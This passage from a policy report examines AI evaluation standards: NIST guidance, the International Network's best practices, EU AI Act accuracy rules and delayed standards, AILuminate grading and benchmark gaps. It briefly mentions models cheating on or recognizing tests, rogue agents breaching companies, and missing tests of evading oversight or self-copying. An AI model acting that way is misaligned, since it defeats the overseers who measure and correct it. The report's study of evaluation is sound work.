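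Other definitions omit details needed to interpret the metric. NIST labels "compliance rate," the percentage of prompts that a model complies with, as a safety metric. Whether a high rate is good depends on whether the prompts ask for help with crimes or are harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The catalog also lists CrowS-Pairs under fairness, although Wallach and colleagues criticized that benchmark for leaving crowdworkers to decide what a stereotype is. NIST's disclaimer covers this, but a company could easily mistake a listing on a government website for a recommendation. The labels are also unsettled, since some entries are marked "Accurate & Bias-Managed," which is not one of the seven characteristics in version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework.

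NIST's AI 800-2 deals mainly with procedure, advising technical staff on how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results. NIST released a first draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy is not a sufficient aim for an evaluation, and urged NIST to widen the draft's focus to cover how reliably models perform as well as what they can do.

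NIST's guidance still seems to be a draft. The International Network cited the January version in July, and a December list of news from NIST's AI center doesn't include a final version, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. Separate NIST documents cover statistical analysis (AI 800-3) and uplift studies.

Purchasing requirements can make companies more likely to follow voluntary guidance. NIST's center has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI during procurement for a federal platform called USAi. If agencies asked sellers for results that followed AI 800-2, any company that wanted their business would have a strong reason to follow it.

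### What the International Network agrees on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its focus to measurement. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After workshops in San Diego in 2025, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and completed its first full guidance document in July.

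NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The members agree that evaluators should:

- decide before testing what they want to find out, and define the quality they are measuring
- inspect the benchmark's questions where possible, and check for saturation and contamination
- grade every model by the same criteria
- adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those that produce the final score
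- record the model's version, its provider, its settings and whether its safeguards were on
- run each question several times and report the uncertainty in the result
- compare an AI judge's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample
- keep complete logs and read them for cheating, misunderstood instructions and signs that the model recognized the test

The document leaves three questions open:

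- whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice
- which practices an evaluator with little money should put first
- how to measure evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes what some members have written separately about these and other problems. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision their work will inform, start with light tests, and test further only if those find something. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system instead of the model inside it. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold dangerous material such as data on chemical weapons or details of successful jailbreaks.

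The agreed practices have drawbacks. Setting aside some of a benchmark's questions for the final score avoids inflating it but makes it much less precise. The document suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and only 20% to 30% for the final score, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and a score of 90% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, twice the margin on the full set.

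Two evaluators can also follow the document and rank the same models in opposite orders. The document requires the same grading for every model but allows different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. Suppose model A scores 70% with a standard prompt and 72% with its best known prompt, while model B scores 60% and 80%. A is ahead with the standard prompt, but B is ahead when each model gets its best one. Using the best prompts is better for judging how dangerous a model could be when used by skilled people, while using the standard prompt may better predict what ordinary users will get. Under the document's guidance, evaluators should choose according to their purpose and explain the choice, which at least lets readers see why two reports disagree.

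According to NAAIMES, the same model's abilities can differ materially from one host to another, because the companies that host it may run it with different settings or in a compressed form. Evaluators should therefore compare a few early results with published scores and investigate large gaps.

The document's biggest limitation is its scope, which excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed every instruction would get a carefully measured score but no guidance on whether it was good enough. The network plans to address agents next.

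The vocabulary isn't settled. NIST uses "performance optimization" for what the network calls "capability elicitation," although the United States belongs to the network and the NIST and network documents are supposed to complement each other. The network also uses "evaluation" for what many researchers call a "benchmark."

### Article 15 and the late European standards

The EU's AI Act is legally binding but vague about measurement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no benchmark or minimum level, but it requires the European Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

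Two providers could therefore declare different metrics, one its sensitivity and the other its overall accuracy, as the sellers of the skin cancer programs X and Y did. Both would have declared a metric, so a regulator who objected would have to dispute whether that metric was "relevant."

Harmonized standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill this gap. Companies don't have to follow them, but a system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A company that doesn't follow the standards has to demonstrate compliance another way.

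The standards are very late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| May 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act and postpones the high-risk rules, partly because the standards are missing |
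| October 2026 | The first harmonized standard appears, on quality management |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate |

The only finished standard covers how a provider organizes its work. A company could have excellent quality-checking procedures and still lack an agreed way to measure accuracy. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the risk management standard as under development.

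The accuracy standard is also unfinished. It will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard that covers both exam grading and credit scoring is unlikely to set an accuracy threshold that suits either. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, Germany's standards body, DIN's project on this part started on August 4, 2026, two days after the AI Act's general date of application.

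In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on AI standards. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they called this an exceptional and temporary measure and said their AI committee would start preparing the next version immediately after publication. Companies may therefore have to comply with the first version while the next is being written.

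Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any and instead pointed developers to the code of practice. European Parliament Research notes that following the code, unlike following a harmonized standard, does not give developers a presumption of compliance.

### How AILuminate turns violations into grades

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released version 1.0 of its safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024 (Ghosh, Frase et al., 2025). The benchmark covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, weapons, and bad advice on subjects such as medicine. Half of its roughly 24,000 prompts are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the rest hidden for the official test. A group of AI models judges whether each response breaks a written standard.

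The grade depends on the violation rate, which is the share of responses that break the standard. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons compares this rate with that of a reference system based on fairly small models with public weights. The figures in the last column below are based on a hypothetical reference rate of 2%.

| Grade | Condition | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
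| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

Most buyers don't know whether a violation rate of 1.6% is good, so comparing it with other models' rates helps. But a relative grade can change even when the model hasn't. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference system with a rate of 1%, a model at 1.6% would drop from Good to Fair. Grades also hide differences within a band. Models at 1.1% and 2.9% would both be Good in the table, although the second breaks the standard more than twice as often.

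An overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. If the 12,000 prompts were divided equally among the 12 harms, a model that gave 100 dangerous answers about weapons and broke no other rule would have an overall rate of 0.83%. It would be graded Very Good even though it failed one in ten weapons prompts.

The top grade, Excellent, requires accurate judges as well as a safe model. If the judges wrongly marked 5 of every 1,000 harmless responses as violations, a perfect model would have a measured violation rate of 0.5% and could not earn the grade. Like most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, version 1.0 also tests only single exchanges, so it cannot detect a model that produces harmful responses only after repeated requests.

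Still, unlike the government efforts, AILuminate has something resembling all four elements of the refrigerator test. It could become a requirement if buyers or insurers began to demand a certain grade.

### US testing and auditing commitments

The US government has focused on getting companies to accept testing. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit models to NIST's AI center, which would examine them for national security risks. The announcement soon disappeared from the web. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed it because of sensitivities within the White House.

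In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Outsiders can use such a framework to compare models only if they know its tasks, its scoring and the results. For example, when Britain's AISI tested two versions of Astra, it disclosed that the network was undefended and that security updates were missing. Without those details, "broke in every time" would have sounded like a prediction about real companies.

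NIST's center, now abbreviated CAISSI, is also acquiring benchmarks through partners. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from their partnership. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the newest set of voluntary commitments, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord also sets a January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls.

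The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to know what the auditors will check them against. Internal controls are also different from measurements, so an auditor could confirm that a company tests every model before release and that a senior manager signs the result, without judging whether the test is any good.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

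Standards bodies could save time by adopting existing tests, but these may not cover what regulators want to know. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules. Most of the relevant questions concerned problems such as a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself to other computers, or develop AI on its own.

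A count of zero in a sample that large is unlikely to be a classification error, even though an AI model did the sorting. But the count covers only the benchmarks in the study. Specialized tests of some of these abilities exist, including RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025 to test the skills a model would need to copy itself. The gap is probably due in large part to test format. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model knows a fact about computer networks, but an evaluator has to give an agent a network to find out whether the agent can spread through it. The International Network left tests of agents for later, so the best-developed guidance covers the kind of test least suited to assessing these dangers.

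*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, reviews about 110 publications and groups the problems with benchmarks under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming. It notes that the AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places. They are expected to inform the requirements in Article 15 and the decision about which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and so face stricter rules. A flawed benchmark could therefore change a company's legal duties as well as its reputation.

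The review cannot show how common these flaws are. The reviewers began with one well-known critique from 2021, followed citations to others, and left out papers that mainly introduced new benchmarks, so the papers they collected were naturally critical. The review is more useful as a list of things to check. Bean and colleagues found many of the same problems when they reviewed benchmarks directly.

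*AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarizes the remedies. Benchmarks should have clear documentation and well-defined tasks and metrics, account for different cultures, test abilities that matter in the real world, and change over time to prevent gaming and contamination. It also recommends that policymakers help decide which benchmarks people can trust. That would go further than NIST's catalog, because somebody would have to tell the creators of popular benchmarks that their benchmarks had failed.

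### Whether everyone should use the same tests

The simplest argument for uniform tests is that people could compare the results. If every developer in Stanford HAI's comparison had been required to run the same safety tests, a hospital would not have to guess at missing results.

Uniform tests would also leave less room for selective reporting. If a model's rank varied at random across 20 benchmarks, its best result would on average put it ahead of about 95% of its competitors. A developer free to choose which benchmark to report could advertise that result for an average model. Real rankings are not random, but Desai and colleagues found that the rankings from some groups of safety benchmarks were nearly unrelated.

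NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they receive the model. A company that named its benchmark in advance could not pick the luckiest of 20 results, even if a competitor named a different benchmark. But the company could still choose a benchmark on which its previous model did well, so preregistration does not fully replace a common test.

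Without a common outside standard, an auditor can only check whether a company followed its own policy, so a company can pass by following a weak one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign auditors to companies. It would also collect fees from AI companies that chose to take part and use the money to support new auditors.

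The last feature goes further than financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board oversees the auditors but companies still choose and pay them. An auditor that didn't depend on a developer for its next contract would have less reason to be lenient. But the fees are voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would also need to decide what its auditors should measure, which all the other efforts are still trying to settle.

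The proposal exaggerates when it says that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select. NIST's center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, and AISI is a government body. The proposal's point is much stronger for models that outsiders can test only with the developer's permission.

NIST argues against uniform AI evaluation because people use AI in too many ways for one approach to suit them all. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST announced with a draft in August, describes a four-stage method by which an organization builds its own assessment. The organization starts from its objectives and assembles testing events and tools that produce data on the qualities it cares about. The method is intended to give different organizations, such as a bank and a hospital, different tests.

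This is a good objection to requiring the same questions or pass marks everywhere, but it is much weaker against common rules for reporting. The bank and the hospital can both disclose how many attempts the system got, how often the judge was wrong and how wide the margin of error is, and both can use the same definition of "attack success rate" without losing anything.

Gaming is a bigger problem for a uniform test than for a collection of different ones, because every developer has a reason to train for it. Keeping the questions secret helps, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data. Replacing the questions regularly also helps, but makes it harder to compare results over time. If one model scores 80% on this year's version and another scores 85% on next year's, the second version may just be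 easier. An evaluator can check by giving an older model both versions. If its score rises from 60% to 65%, the newer questions probably account for most of the 5-point difference between the first two models. Developers would have to agree to keep old models available and unchanged for this check.

Fixing a standard too early is also risky. Models saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4 in 14 months, while European standards bodies took 41 months to produce their first harmonized standard for the AI Act. If those bodies had written test questions into the standard at the start, leading models could have mastered the questions long before publication. An outdated standard would be worse than having none where the law presumes that anyone who meets it has complied, since a company could use an easy test as a legal defense.

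Waiting to set standards also has a drawback, because each company continues to set its own test in the meantime. It is safer to standardize procedures before test questions, because the advice to adjust prompts on separate data, or to check an AI judge against human judgments, will still be sound when today's benchmarks are saturated. Standards bodies could adopt that advice now and leave the choice of questions to documents that they can replace quickly.

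The hardest disagreement is over who should write the tests. Choosing the questions means judging which harms matter, and giving an overall grade, as AILuminate does, also means judging how much each harm counts. Many of those with the expertise to make these judgments have a stake in them. MLCommons includes companies that develop AI. Meta, which also develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, the year before Scale published its benchmark for government agencies. These ties would give a rival reason to distrust a bad grade, even though they don't show that a test is biased.

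Official standards bodies also face this distrust. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Test questions often have to stay secret to be useful, but the names of the people who wrote them, their employers and their reasons for including one harm and leaving out another can be made public.
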